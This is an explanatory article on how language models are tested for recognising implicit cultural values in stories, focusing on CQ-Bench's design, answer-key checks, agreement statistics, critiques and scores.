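# Measuring whether language models understand the cultural values expressed in stories and survey-style statements

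## What it means to recognise a cultural value in a text

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can read and write ordinary language. Researchers have built tests of whether these models can tell which values a text expresses, meaning what the people in a story approve of, object to or feel obliged to do. In these tests, nobody in the story states the values directly. The tests draw much of their material from cross-national opinion surveys and the psychology of values. A central example is CQ-Bench, a set of short stories with questions, which Liu, Dey and colleagues introduced in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025).

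An invented scene shows what such a test requires. Three colleagues are having lunch. Marta says her brother inherited some money from an aunt and quit his job. "He fishes," she says. "He's forty-one." Daniel says his father drove a bus until his knees gave out, because the town had taught him to read and the least he could do in return was get people to work on time. Priya asks what Marta's brother tells people at parties when they ask what he does, and Marta says he has stopped going to parties.

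Nobody at the table says that people have a duty to work, so a reader has to infer it. She has to see that the topic is whether someone who can afford not to work should work anyway, and that fishing and aunts are irrelevant. She has to recognise "He's forty-one" as a reproach, which takes some knowledge of when people usually retire. She also has to work out the reason for the reproach. Daniel's remark that his father felt he owed something to the town suggests a duty to society rather than a related idea, such as that people who don't work turn lazy. Without that remark, the scene would fit either idea about equally well, and it would be hard to refute a reader who thought Marta was merely envious.

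### Statements, attitudes and values

Liu and colleagues define a cultural value as a statement paired with an attitude. The statement is a survey-style sentence or question on which people can take a position, such as "Work is a duty towards society", and the attitude is the position someone takes. Agreeing with this statement is one cultural value, and disagreeing with it is another. The available attitudes depend on the question. The statement about work allows agree, disagree or neither, while a question about whether the government should have the right to film people in public places has four answers, from "definitely should not" to "definitely should".

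CQ-Bench uses the word "value" loosely. One of its statements concerns how often journalists cover elections fairly, which is a belief about how things are. Another concerns how often a person prays, which is a habit. Social scientists usually define values more narrowly. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers question models on such matters, defines an attitude as an evaluation of a particular object, and a value as a broader evaluation, shared by a group, of a whole array of objects. By that standard, most of what CQ-Bench counts as cultural values are attitudes or beliefs. The looser usage does no harm if readers remember it when interpreting the scores. A model that does well on CQ-Bench has shown that it can work out how characters would answer a questionnaire, but it may not have identified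 the deeper commitments behind those answers.

The statements come from two overlapping sources, the World Values Survey and GlobalOpinionQA. The World Values Survey is an international research project that has interviewed people about their beliefs since 1981. Its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, and an eighth began in January 2024. GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) assembled it for a different purpose, to compare a model's opinions with those of people in different countries. Of its questions, 353 come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and the other 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of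 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A typical Pew item asks how far respondents agree that "men make better business executives than women do".

Both surveys give test builders questions that social scientists have already tried out on people in many countries, with fixed answers that a program can score. Such questions are hard to find elsewhere, but they were written for interviews and were never meant as labels for what a fictional character believes.

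### The Schwartz values

Other tests work with values in a broader sense, and most often with the scheme of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, which dates from 1992, a basic value is a goal that holds across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and guides how they live. Attitudes and norms concern particular actions or objects. Values, as Schwartz (2022) puts the contrast, reach beyond them. The theory has ten values, and their order matters:

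| Value | Goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
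| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

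The list forms a circle, with the last value, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because one act can serve both. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who defies an authority acts on self-direction, and perhaps stimulation, but goes against conformity. Among the four broader groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own interests) opposes self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others).

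Schwartz always regarded the circle of values as continuous, like the circle of colours, and the divisions between the ten values as partly arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into nineteen values instead. It splits self-direction into thought and action, security into personal and societal, and universalism into concern for people, nature and tolerance. It also divides power, conformity and benevolence, and adds face (keeping up one's public image) and humility at the borders between the original values. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the nineteen distinctions and, for the most part, their predicted order around the circle. The finer distinctions can matter in practice. In an earlier study of Italy, Spain and Germany that the paper describes, people who cared strongly about the stability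 of society were more likely to expect harm from immigration, while concern for one's own safety did not predict that expectation.

Because the circle places similar values close together, a model that answers "conformity" when the correct answer is tradition makes a much smaller mistake than one that answers "stimulation". A score that only counts right and wrong answers treats the two mistakes alike. The choice of scheme matters just as much. The lunch scene has a fairly clear answer in CQ-Bench's terms, but in Schwartz's terms it could be conformity (Daniel's father met an obligation), universalism (he cared about society at large) or benevolence (the town was his own). Schwartz holds that an attitude typically relates to more than one value, so it is reasonable for a reader to hesitate here.

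### Recognition, orientation and prediction

Researchers have given models the same survey statements for three different purposes, and it is easy to mistake the results of one for those of another. With "Work is a duty towards society", a researcher can test recognition by asking the model whether the people at Marta's lunch table agree, orientation by asking whether the model itself agrees, and prediction by asking how a secondary-school graduate in rural South America would be likely to answer.

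In a recognition task, the text determines the correct answer. CQ-Bench tests recognition in three ways, giving the model a statement, a list of candidate values, or neither. In one example, the statement is "The only acceptable religion is my religion", and the correct answer is "disagree" because the story conveys disagreement with it. The model's own view of other religions does not affect the answer, and neither do religious attitudes in whatever country the characters seem to come from.

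Orientation has no correct answer, so a model's departure from survey responses isn't an error. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In surveys, 41.2% of American respondents and 83.08% of Russian respondents had chosen the economy. The gap is evidence about whose opinions the model's answers resemble.

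Prediction has a correct answer, which comes from data about a population. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) turns the World Values Survey into a prediction test. Each item pairs a person's demographic details with a question, and the model has to produce the rating that the person gave. With 94,728 participants and hundreds of questions, the test has more than 20 million items. A smaller version, described in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), keeps 36 questions and three facts about the respondent (continent, level of education, and the kind of area they live in). Zhao and colleagues compared the distribution of each model's answers with the human distribution using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to be shifted, and how far, to match the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.2 on 75.0% of the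 questions, and the much smaller Alpaca-7B on 11.1%. Both models are long out of date, so the figures mainly illustrate how the scoring works.

A model can be good at one of these things and bad at another. It may also use one as a shortcut for another, which is worse because it can look like success. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. It assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", an answer that only about 31% of Russian respondents had given. If a model relied on that view of Russians when reading a story about a man in Kazan who doesn't mind his daughter moving in with her boyfriend, it would misjudge his attitude. A test in which every character held the typical views of their country would not catch this. Liu and colleagues assign attitudes to their statements at random, so a model gets little help from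 national averages or its own leanings.

### Why a model's own answers do not show recognition

Recognition can't be inferred from orientation. A model that gives sensible, human-like answers to a values survey may still be unable to spot values in a story, even if its answers are perfectly steady. People often describe accurately views they reject. Nor does a refusal to answer survey questions show that a model can't recognise values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) observes that some models decline to answer contested survey questions, and that safety training which suppresses opinions makes a model less usable as a survey subject. Both points concern orientation. A model that won't say whether it approves of divorce may be perfectly able to report that a character approves of it.

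In practice, a model's answers also depend on how they are collected. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave World Values Survey questions to four fairly small models and varied how he asked. He put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared gaps between a model's answers and a country's. By this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians, the most distant pair, are 0.069 apart. When one model, Mistral, reasoned before answering and he sampled many answers, it was 0.022 from the Americans, about as close as another Western country. When he took only its single most probable response, the distance rose to 0.188, much further than Iranians are from Americans.

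Libovický also found that averages can make a model seem more like people than it is. People's answers to different questions are weakly correlated. For example, those who want a larger role for religion are somewhat more likely to want mothers of small children at home. Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated. Their pattern of correlations was further from the American pattern (1.62 on his measure) than any two of the human populations were from each other (0.64 to 0.95), even in the set-up where the model's average answers came closest.

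Larger and newer models may well give more stable answers than these four, but the problem has not gone away. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models on scenarios with two defensible choices and no answer key. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale depending on how the question was framed, but the ranking of the models held up. This suggests that orientation tests can compare models even where a single score means little. *GYROval* also cites a study in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had almost no relation to how they completed everyday situations in free text (a median rank correlation of about 0.04).

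Even consistent survey answers would not establish that a model holds a value. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* uses psychology's distinction between reliability, which is getting the same result on repeated measurement, and validity, which is measuring what one intended to measure. A model might give the same answer about God every time, and that answer might still tell us nothing about any value that guides what it writes. Libovický acknowledges this limit in his own method, since a model can favour a value in a survey and then produce text that contradicts it. Survey answers are even weaker evidence that a model can recognise a value in someone else's text. The only good evidence of that comes from tests that supply a text.

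### Cultural intelligence

The "CQ" in CQ-Bench stands for cultural intelligence, by analogy with IQ. The term comes from management research. Earley and Ang (2003) used it in *Cultural Intelligence* to explain why some people settle into a foreign workplace while others who are equally able at home do not. Riva (2005), in a review of the book, quotes their definition of it as "a person's capability to adapt to new cultural contexts". Cultural intelligence has three parts. Cognition is the ability to find patterns in cultural cues, motivation is the wish and the confidence to engage with other people, and behaviour is the ability to act on both.

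Ang, Van Dyne and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural Intelligence*, divided cultural intelligence into four parts: knowledge of other cultures, metacognition, motivation and behaviour. They use "metacognition" for how people acquire such knowledge, check it and revise it during an encounter. In their studies, metacognition and knowledge predicted how well people judged intercultural situations, while motivation and behaviour predicted how well they adapted to living in them.

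In their paper's subtitle, Liu and colleagues claim to test the metacognitive part of cultural intelligence. They describe cultural intelligence as an outsider's ability to interpret unfamiliar and ambiguous cues. The definition in *CQ*, a book by Earley, Ang and Joo-Seng Tan, is similar but also requires the outsider to respond appropriately, which CQ-Bench doesn't test. The benchmark tests only some of the interpretive part, too. A model reads a finished story and answers. It never meets anyone, discovers that it has misjudged them and changes its mind, which is much of what Ang and colleagues mean by metacognition. It also isn't obvious that the model is an outsider, since the characters' attitudes are drawn at random and don't represent any particular culture. "Cultural intelligence" is therefore too broad a name for the skill tested. "Inferring unstated attitudes from conversation" is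 a more modest description, and that skill is also worth measuring.

### Scoring answers and measuring agreement

Because recognition has correct answers, researchers can score it with the ordinary tools of classification. Suppose a story conveys five values and a model names four, of which three are right. Its precision is the share of its answers that are right, 3/4 or 0.75. Its recall is the share of the right answers that it found, 3/5 or 0.60. A model could get perfect recall by naming everything, or high precision by naming only the one value it was sure of, so researchers usually combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

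F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is only 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55.

When some answer categories are much larger than others, macro-F1 is more informative than accuracy because it averages the categories' F1 scores with equal weight. Suppose the correct answer is "agree" for 90 of 100 items and "disagree" for the other 10. A model that always answers "agree" is 90% accurate even though it misses every "disagree" item. Its F1 is about 0.95 for "agree" and zero for "disagree", so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

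Somebody has to supply the correct answers, and it matters whether people would give the same ones. Raw agreement overstates this, because two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck between two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers judge whether a certain value is present in each of 50 stories. Both say yes to 35 stories and both say no to 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each reader saying yes to five of them. They therefore agree on 40 of 50 stories, or 0.80, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Each reader said yes to 40 stories, so by chance both would say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would say no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) /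 (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, but it works with any number of raters, even when some have skipped items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than expected by chance. Alpha can also take account of how far apart two answers are, so that "agree" against "neither" counts as a smaller disagreement than "agree" against "disagree". This is useful for survey answers, which are mostly ordered. It helps less with the looser question of which value a story expresses, where people often agree rather poorly and a model's "error" may be an answer many readers would have given.

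## Writing and checking the test stories

Liu and colleagues chose the answers for CQ-Bench before the stories were written, whereas makers of reading tests usually start with a text and then decide what it means. The answers were lists of statements and attitudes, and a language model wrote stories to match them. Every story therefore comes with an answer key. The key is right only if the story conveys the values on its list, and most of the work went into checking that it does.

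### From statements to stories

The main set of stories uses 50 statements from the World Values Survey that an earlier project, CultureLLM, had used to adapt models to different cultures. The statements cover seven topics, including migration, security and science. For four single-topic sets, Liu and colleagues picked another 24 political, 23 religious, 27 social and 28 ethical statements by hand. They left out questions that didn't suit their format, such as how many times a week someone goes to church, but kept one about how often someone prays.

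For each story, Liu and colleagues drew five statements and gave each one an attitude at random. A story might have to show people who consider work a duty towards society, think that voters are very often bribed, and never pray. They also drew one of seven settings, including a school, a restaurant and an aeroplane. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote the scene. They instructed it to include several rounds of conversation, to reflect all five values without stating or rephrasing them, and to make the values hard for a human reader to spot. They discarded any story under 400 words. The remaining stories were 500 to 900 words long, and most had four or five characters.

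They made 1,000 stories: 500 in the main set, 100 for each of the four topics, and 100 in which the characters differ. In the first 900, everyone in a story is supposed to share the same five attitudes. In the last 100, each of four characters has their own attitude to each statement, so Alice may agree that work is a duty while Raj disagrees.

The stories then went through three checks. In the incorporation check, GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, compared each story with its list of values and reported any that were missing. GPT-4o-mini then added dialogue to supply them. In the consistency check, GPT-4o looked for characters who contradicted an assigned value, which tended to happen when the value went against prevailing social norms. For instance, if every character was supposed to agree that children suffer when women go to work, GPT-4o-mini might add one who objected. GPT-4o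 rewrote these speeches because GPT-4o-mini kept returning to the original stance. In the implicitness check, GPT-4o-mini looked for speeches that made a value too obvious and reworded them.

For the final validation, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o run the incorporation and consistency checks three times and used the majority verdict. They removed values missing from the stories from the answer key. They dropped contradicted values from attitude detection but kept them in value selection, making sure the opposite attitude was never among the candidates.

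### Following one value through the rewrite

One of the assigned values was that voters in the country's elections are bribed "very often". GPT-4o-mini first had a character say, "Voter bribing happens so often, it feels like a norm at this point." A program could match that line to the survey question by its wording alone. The model was then told to rewrite it using anecdotes and to imagine a place where people can't safely speak their minds, while keeping the value detectable. In the new version, the character isn't surprised, mentions "rumors and tales around voting", and says it sometimes seems "just part of the landscape now".

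The story no longer mentions bribery, so the rumours could be about stuffed ballot boxes, intimidation or miscounted votes. It conveys the frequency better, since "part of the landscape" reasonably suggests "very often".

How much this matters depends on the task. In attitude detection, the model receives the statement about bribery and only has to judge how often the character thinks it happens, which it can still do from the speech. In value extraction, it receives no statement and has to identify bribery from the story alone. Unless something else in the story mentions bribes, even a careful reader couldn't do that, and a wrong answer would result from a flaw in the story.

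Implicit speech can be clearer than this. In one example that Liu and colleagues gave the model, someone first says that there are no robberies in the area. In the improved version, the speaker remarks that car break-ins are common in other counties and that "at least we don't have to worry about that". The speaker replaces a general claim with a particular case, much as Marta did with her brother at the lunch table, and a reader can still infer the claim.

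In the main set, the rewritten speeches grew from about 20 words to 36 on average. Their similarity to the assigned value, measured by a program that compares sentence meanings, fell from 0.510 to 0.433. Liu and colleagues take the fall as a sign of success because the speeches moved away from the survey wording, but similarity would also fall if a speech lost its content. The religious stories had the lowest similarity of any set (0.355). Models later did worst on those stories, and heavier rewriting may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites are of uneven quality.

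Graded hints would help to separate hard stories from unanswerable ones. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built conversations with varying levels of cultural cues to see whether models choose units of measurement that suit the user's apparent background. CQ-Bench could use a similar approach with little extra work, because an explicit and an implicit version of every rewritten speech already exist. If people recognise the attitude in both versions and a model recognises it only in the explicit one, the model has failed to make an inference. If people also miss it in the implicit version, the rewrite has probably removed the evidence.

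### What the checks removed

The published counts give some idea of how often the writing failed. The "assigned" column below assumes that every story started with its full set of values.

| Set | Stories | Values assigned | Values kept for selection | Items for attitude detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (random) | 500 | 2,500 | 2,099 | 1,665 |
| Political | 100 | 500 | 402 | 301 |
| Social | 100 | 500 | 285 | 213 |
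| Religious | 100 | 500 | 335 | 425 |
| Ethical | 100 | 500 | 351 | 270 |
| Differing characters | 100 | 2,000 | – | 1,540 |

In the main set, about one in six assigned values was still missing after all the repairs, and roughly another one in six seems to have been excluded from attitude detection because a character contradicted it. The social stories lost the most values. The religious row appears to contain an error, since attitude detection excludes values that value selection keeps and should have the smaller number. Swapping the two figures would make the row match the pattern of the main set almost exactly.

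These losses may have undone some of the benefit of assigning attitudes at random. GPT-4o-mini struggled most with attitudes that go against social norms, so those were probably discarded more often. A model could then score somewhat above chance by guessing the socially accepted answer, which random assignment was meant to prevent. The effect may be small. In the social set, "neither agree nor disagree" is the right answer to about a third of the items, as expected if all three answers were kept equally often. But this doesn't show whether unpopular agreements and disagreements were kept as often as popular ones. Liu and colleagues have published the dataset, so anyone could check by counting the remaining attitudes for each statement.

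### How far people agreed with the checks

Liu and colleagues had people repeat the incorporation and consistency checks on 50 stories. For incorporation, they confirmed 98.2% of the values that GPT-4o had accepted, though the abstract of the revised paper gives 94.5%. Either figure would be a good result, and if the sample was the same size, the two differ by about nine values at most, since 50 stories contain no more than 250.

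The kappas (agreement corrected for chance) are harder to reconcile. For the incorporation check, the main text gives 0.658 and the appendix 0.904. The appendix describes its figure as agreement between annotators, so 0.904 might measure agreement among people, and 0.658 agreement between people and GPT-4o. But the same appendix passage gives a kappa of 0.3 for consistency and attributes it to GPT-4o's stricter standard, which only makes sense if that figure measures agreement between people and the model. Until this is resolved, relying on 0.658 is safer.

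The consistency check has a kappa of only 0.3, even though people confirmed 87.4% of the values that GPT-4o had accepted as consistent. Both figures can be right, because the percentage covers only the values that GPT-4o accepted, while kappa also covers those it rejected. The following counts are invented, but they reproduce both figures:

| | People find it consistent | People find a contradiction |
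|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o finds it consistent | 118 | 17 |
| GPT-4o finds a contradiction | 39 | 26 |

GPT-4o accepted 135 values, and people confirmed 118 of them, or 87.4%. Overall, people and GPT-4o agreed on 144 of the 200 values, or 72%. Given how often each said "consistent", they would have agreed on about 60% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.30.

Most of the disagreement in this example comes from the 39 values that GPT-4o rejected and people would have kept. Those rejections make the test smaller but add no wrong answers to the key. If the real counts are similar, as GPT-4o's stricter standard suggests, the low kappa does little harm. The 17 values that GPT-4o accepted and people would have rejected are more worrying. In the human readers' judgement, a character contradicts about one in eight of the values that passed the consistency check. A model that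 detected the contradiction could reasonably choose a different answer from the assigned one, and would be marked wrong.

Kappa can also be low because one answer is much more common than the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare pairs of raters who agree on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 when the raters agree on 40 yeses and 45 noes, but 0.32 when they agree on 80 yeses and 5 noes. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found the same problem in real data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals.

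CQ-Bench's incorporation check could have this problem because most assigned values appear in their stories. Both papers recommend replacing kappa, but with different statistics. A test builder can avoid choosing between them by publishing the four counts, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

None of these figures shows that someone who didn't know the answer could find it. In the prompt for the incorporation check, Liu and colleagues described the list as "values reflected in the story" before asking GPT-4o whether the story reflected them. The human checkers must also have seen the values in order to check for them. It is much easier to notice bribery in a remark about rumours when it has just been mentioned. A blind check would give readers the story and the statement and ask them for the attitude. The attitude detection task does this, and the three people who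 took it often missed the assigned answer.

### Random attitudes and believable people

Assigning attitudes at random prevents a model from relying on national stereotypes or inferring one attitude from another, because it breaks the links between answers that real surveys show. It can also produce unlikely groups of characters. For example, a story may need four people at lunch who all accept only their own religion yet never pray, a combination that exists but would rarely be shared by everyone at a table.

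This is a reasonable tradeoff for a test of recognition. CQ-Bench penalises readers who stereotype by filling in what "people like that" usually think. But good readers also use background knowledge when the evidence is thin, and they are often right to. If a colleague mentions her church three times and then says something ambiguous about divorce, her religion is relevant to what she probably meant. CQ-Bench gives no credit for that kind of inference and may penalise it.

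A test builder could test both skills by making a second set of stories, giving each character five answers that one real respondent gave to the World Values Survey. A model that did much better on these stories than on the random ones would probably be relying on which beliefs tend to go together, though the more natural combinations might also make the stories clearer.

### Stories from a model and text from people

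Having one family of models write and check the stories risks inflating that family's scores. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests, then take their own and each other's. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven to adjust for differences in difficulty. This relative score was on average 0.103 higher on mathematics questions a model had written itself than on a human-made test, and 0.058 higher for language understanding.

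Wrong answers in the key accounted for most of the advantage, an estimated 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that answers its own question wrongly when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and is then marked correct. Familiar subject matter and style contributed much less.

Liu and colleagues fixed CQ-Bench's answers before any model wrote any text, which seems to avoid the worst of this problem, but they then used GPT-4o to select which answers to keep. Suppose GPT-4o-mini habitually uses "rumors and tales" to refer to bribery, and GPT-4o habitually interprets the phrase that way. The value would then stay in the answer key, and OpenAI's other models might identify it more easily than people or other companies' models would.

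GPT-4o also grades the free-text answers in value extraction, and there is evidence that having one model both write and grade a test increases the bias in its favor. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation tests made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Even when an independent program did the scoring, each model ranked somewhat higher on its own test than on the others' tests. This advantage grew when the model also graded its own test. For Claude Opus 4, it rose from about 0.09 of a place to 0.55, in a ranking of only three models.

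The result may not fully apply to CQ-Bench. Xu and colleagues worked mostly with languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, and they expect weaker effects in languages like English, where models write more varied prose. CQ-Bench tested GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini didn't come first in any of the three tasks, so any advantage it had wasn't large enough to decide the ranking.

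Sameness may be the bigger problem. Although the prompt called for variety, Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts, even on different topics, resembled each other more than they resembled other models' texts. CQ-Bench has a thousand stories in seven settings, all written by one small model, GPT-4o-mini. A model trained on some of these stories and tested on others could improve just by learning how GPT-4o-mini hints at values.

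As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues suggest using several models that paraphrase each other's questions and compare answers before settling on the answer key. Their full method, which also gives less weight to the more biased test writers, raised the correlation between results on generated and human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. For CQ-Bench, it would help just to have models from two or three other companies write some of the stories and check the rest.

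The main alternative is to find text that people have written and label it afterwards. Its wording and hints are ones that people really use. But annotators have to infer the writer's attitude, and when they disagree, there is no answer key to settle who was right. A model may also have seen the text in training, whereas newly generated stories avoid this problem until they have been online for a while.

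Some builders combine the two approaches. For *CEDAR*, a test of emotional reactions in seven languages, *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) describes using a model's provisional labels to pick out items that people from different cultures would react to differently. People then decided the final labels of all 10,962 items. This is sensible because a model's mistake at the first stage usually leaves an item out of the test rather than putting a wrong answer in the key. However, people never see the differences the model misses. Other builders accept a label when two models agree on it, which saves human labour but keeps any mistake that both models make.

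For values, researchers could also combine real speech with known answers, though this would be expensive. They could have volunteers fill in the survey, record them talking over lunch, and use their survey answers as the answer key. People don't always say what they think, so human readers would still have to confirm that each attitude came through in the conversation.

### The objection from anthropology

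Anthropologists have a more basic criticism of such tests. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 hand-picked culture benchmarks. They argue that most benchmarks treat culture as a collection of facts or a set of shared preferences, while anthropologists see it as something people do in particular situations, often in disagreement with one another. Much of this criticism also applies to CQ-Bench, which was not among the 20.

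They identify six recurring faults:

- Builders take text from platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban.
- They treat countries as cultures.
- They let a few annotators speak for a whole group.
- They reduce moral judgement to survey scales.
- They take the majority view as the correct answer, as though everyone in a culture agreed.
- They strip situations of their context.

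The first fault is the most common in their tally, marked for every benchmark but one. The tally is only a rough guide. One of its 21 entries, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models, not a benchmark. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative, and their argument doesn't depend on the numbers.

CQ-Bench avoids two of the faults entirely. It doesn't equate cultures with countries, and no annotator has to speak for a group, because the answers come from a random draw. It also takes no text directly from Reddit or Wikipedia, although GPT-4o-mini was trained on a great deal of online text and may well reproduce its writers' outlook. The stories give more context than a bare survey question does. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend scenario-based narratives for this reason, but they warn that scenarios are often generic, with no history between the characters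 and no differences in power. A CQ-Bench scenario such as "five people on an aeroplane" fits that description fairly well.

The other two criticisms are stronger. CQ-Bench takes both its statements and its answer options from surveys, so a character's view of work must be recorded as "agree", "disagree" or "neither". Daniel's father, who drove a bus because he felt he owed the town something, would count as "agree", and so would a man who thinks the unemployed should be made to sweep the streets. The benchmark also assumes consensus, and its consistency check enforces it. When a character objected to the idea that working mothers harm their children, GPT-4o rewrote her speech until she accepted it. To an anthropologist, that objection might have been the most interesting thing in the story. Only the 100 stories with differing characters allow dissent, and even in those, each character has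 one settled attitude to each statement.

A defender of CQ-Bench can reply that its makers needed the characters to agree so that answers could be scored, and weren't describing how people live. If a story has one correct answer, all its characters have to express the same value. If it has several, the question must name a character, as it does in the last 100 stories. The defender can add that the benchmark makes no claim about what any real group believes, so it can't misrepresent one. When a model fails on a story with a known answer, the makers can also check the speech meant to convey the value to see whether the fault lies with the model or the story. An ethnographer's account of a real quarrel may have no agreed answer to check against.

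This reply works if CQ-Bench tests the ability to infer unstated attitudes, but not if it tests cultural intelligence. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend having community members help write the scenarios and check the scoring, and keeping their disagreements in the data. Test builders could do some of this without giving up control. They could assign the values as before, have people from a particular place write the conversations, and ask other people from the same place which attitudes they find in them. Where those readers disagreed, the answer key could record the full distribution of their answers.

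## Detecting the attitude a story expresses

In attitude detection, a model reads a CQ-Bench story, one statement and a fixed set of answers, and picks the answer that fits the story. The statement reveals the topic, so the model no longer has to infer it. For the lunch scene, a reader would see "Work is a duty towards society" and only have to choose an answer.

Some statements have two possible answers, such as "very good" and "very bad" for having a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, and others have three or four. A model that guessed at random would be right half the time on statements with two answers and a quarter of the time on those with four. For most stories, the question is about the characters as a group. For the 100 stories in which the characters differ, the question is about one named person, so the model has to keep track of who said what.

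### An older task with an awkward third answer

Researchers have long studied a version of this task with shorter texts, called stance detection. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, collected more than 4,000 tweets and asked people whether each writer was for or against a given target, such as the legalisation of abortion. The tweet didn't have to mention the target. For example, someone who calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is probably against Donald Trump.

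Mohammad and colleagues also saw that a tweet with no sign of support or opposition doesn't show that its writer is neutral, so they gave annotators separate options for "neutral", which required some positive evidence, and "no clue". Fewer than 1% of the tweets were marked neutral, so they merged the two answers into "neither". In the competition that used these tweets, the official score averaged F1 over "favour" and "against" only, as *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (2016) explains. A system still lost precision if it labelled a "neither" tweet as "favour" or "against", but it got no direct credit for labelling the tweet correctly.

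In CQ-Bench, "neither agree nor disagree" is one of the attitudes that Liu and colleagues assigned at random. GPT-4o-mini therefore had to write characters who convey neutrality about, for example, whether work is a duty, whereas people on Twitter almost never conveyed neutrality.

### Scores

Liu and colleagues meant attitude detection to be the easiest of their three tasks. Among the reasoning models they tested, which date from late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored an F1 of 0.622, DeepSeek-R1 0.635, and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini 0.661 in its best set-up. The three people who took the test averaged 0.689. Because a model gives exactly one answer to each question, F1 over all the questions together equals accuracy, so these scores are roughly the share of questions answered correctly.

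Nobody appears to have published CQ-Bench scores for a model released in 2026. The existing scores are for systems that are now nearly two years old, so we can't tell from them whether current models match people on this task.

In value selection, where it had to find the right values in a list of 15, o1 scored 0.809. Its lower score on attitude detection, the supposedly easier task, makes sense because the list in value selection never contains an assigned value's opposite. A model that notices the characters talking about work can choose "Work is a duty towards society – agree" without considering whether they agree. In attitude detection, the model is given the topic and has to identify only the attitude, including fine shades of it.

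Many of the errors are confusions between answers that differ only in degree, such as "probably should" and "definitely should". When Liu and colleagues merged such answers, the accuracy of the better models rose to about 0.8. A model with an accuracy of 0.661 gets about 34 questions in 100 wrong, and a rise to 0.8 would remove 14 of those errors, or about four in ten. A little of the gain comes from chance, because merging four answers into two doubles the success rate of a guess.

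*IssueBench* (2025) found the same pattern when it used models to classify texts on political issues along a five-step scale, from "only pro" through "neutral" to "only con", with refusals as a sixth category. The best classifier, Llama-3.1 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.77, which rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same answer. It almost never mistook a supportive text for an opposing one.

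### What happens when "neither" is an option

Liu and colleagues examined the middle answer separately on the social stories, where every statement has the same three answers. They gave o3-mini the questions in three forms:

| Questions | Answers offered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with "agree" or "disagree" as the correct answer | Agree, disagree | 0.911 |
| The same questions | Agree, disagree, neither | 0.811 |
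| All questions, including those with "neither" as the correct answer | Agree, disagree, neither | 0.700 |

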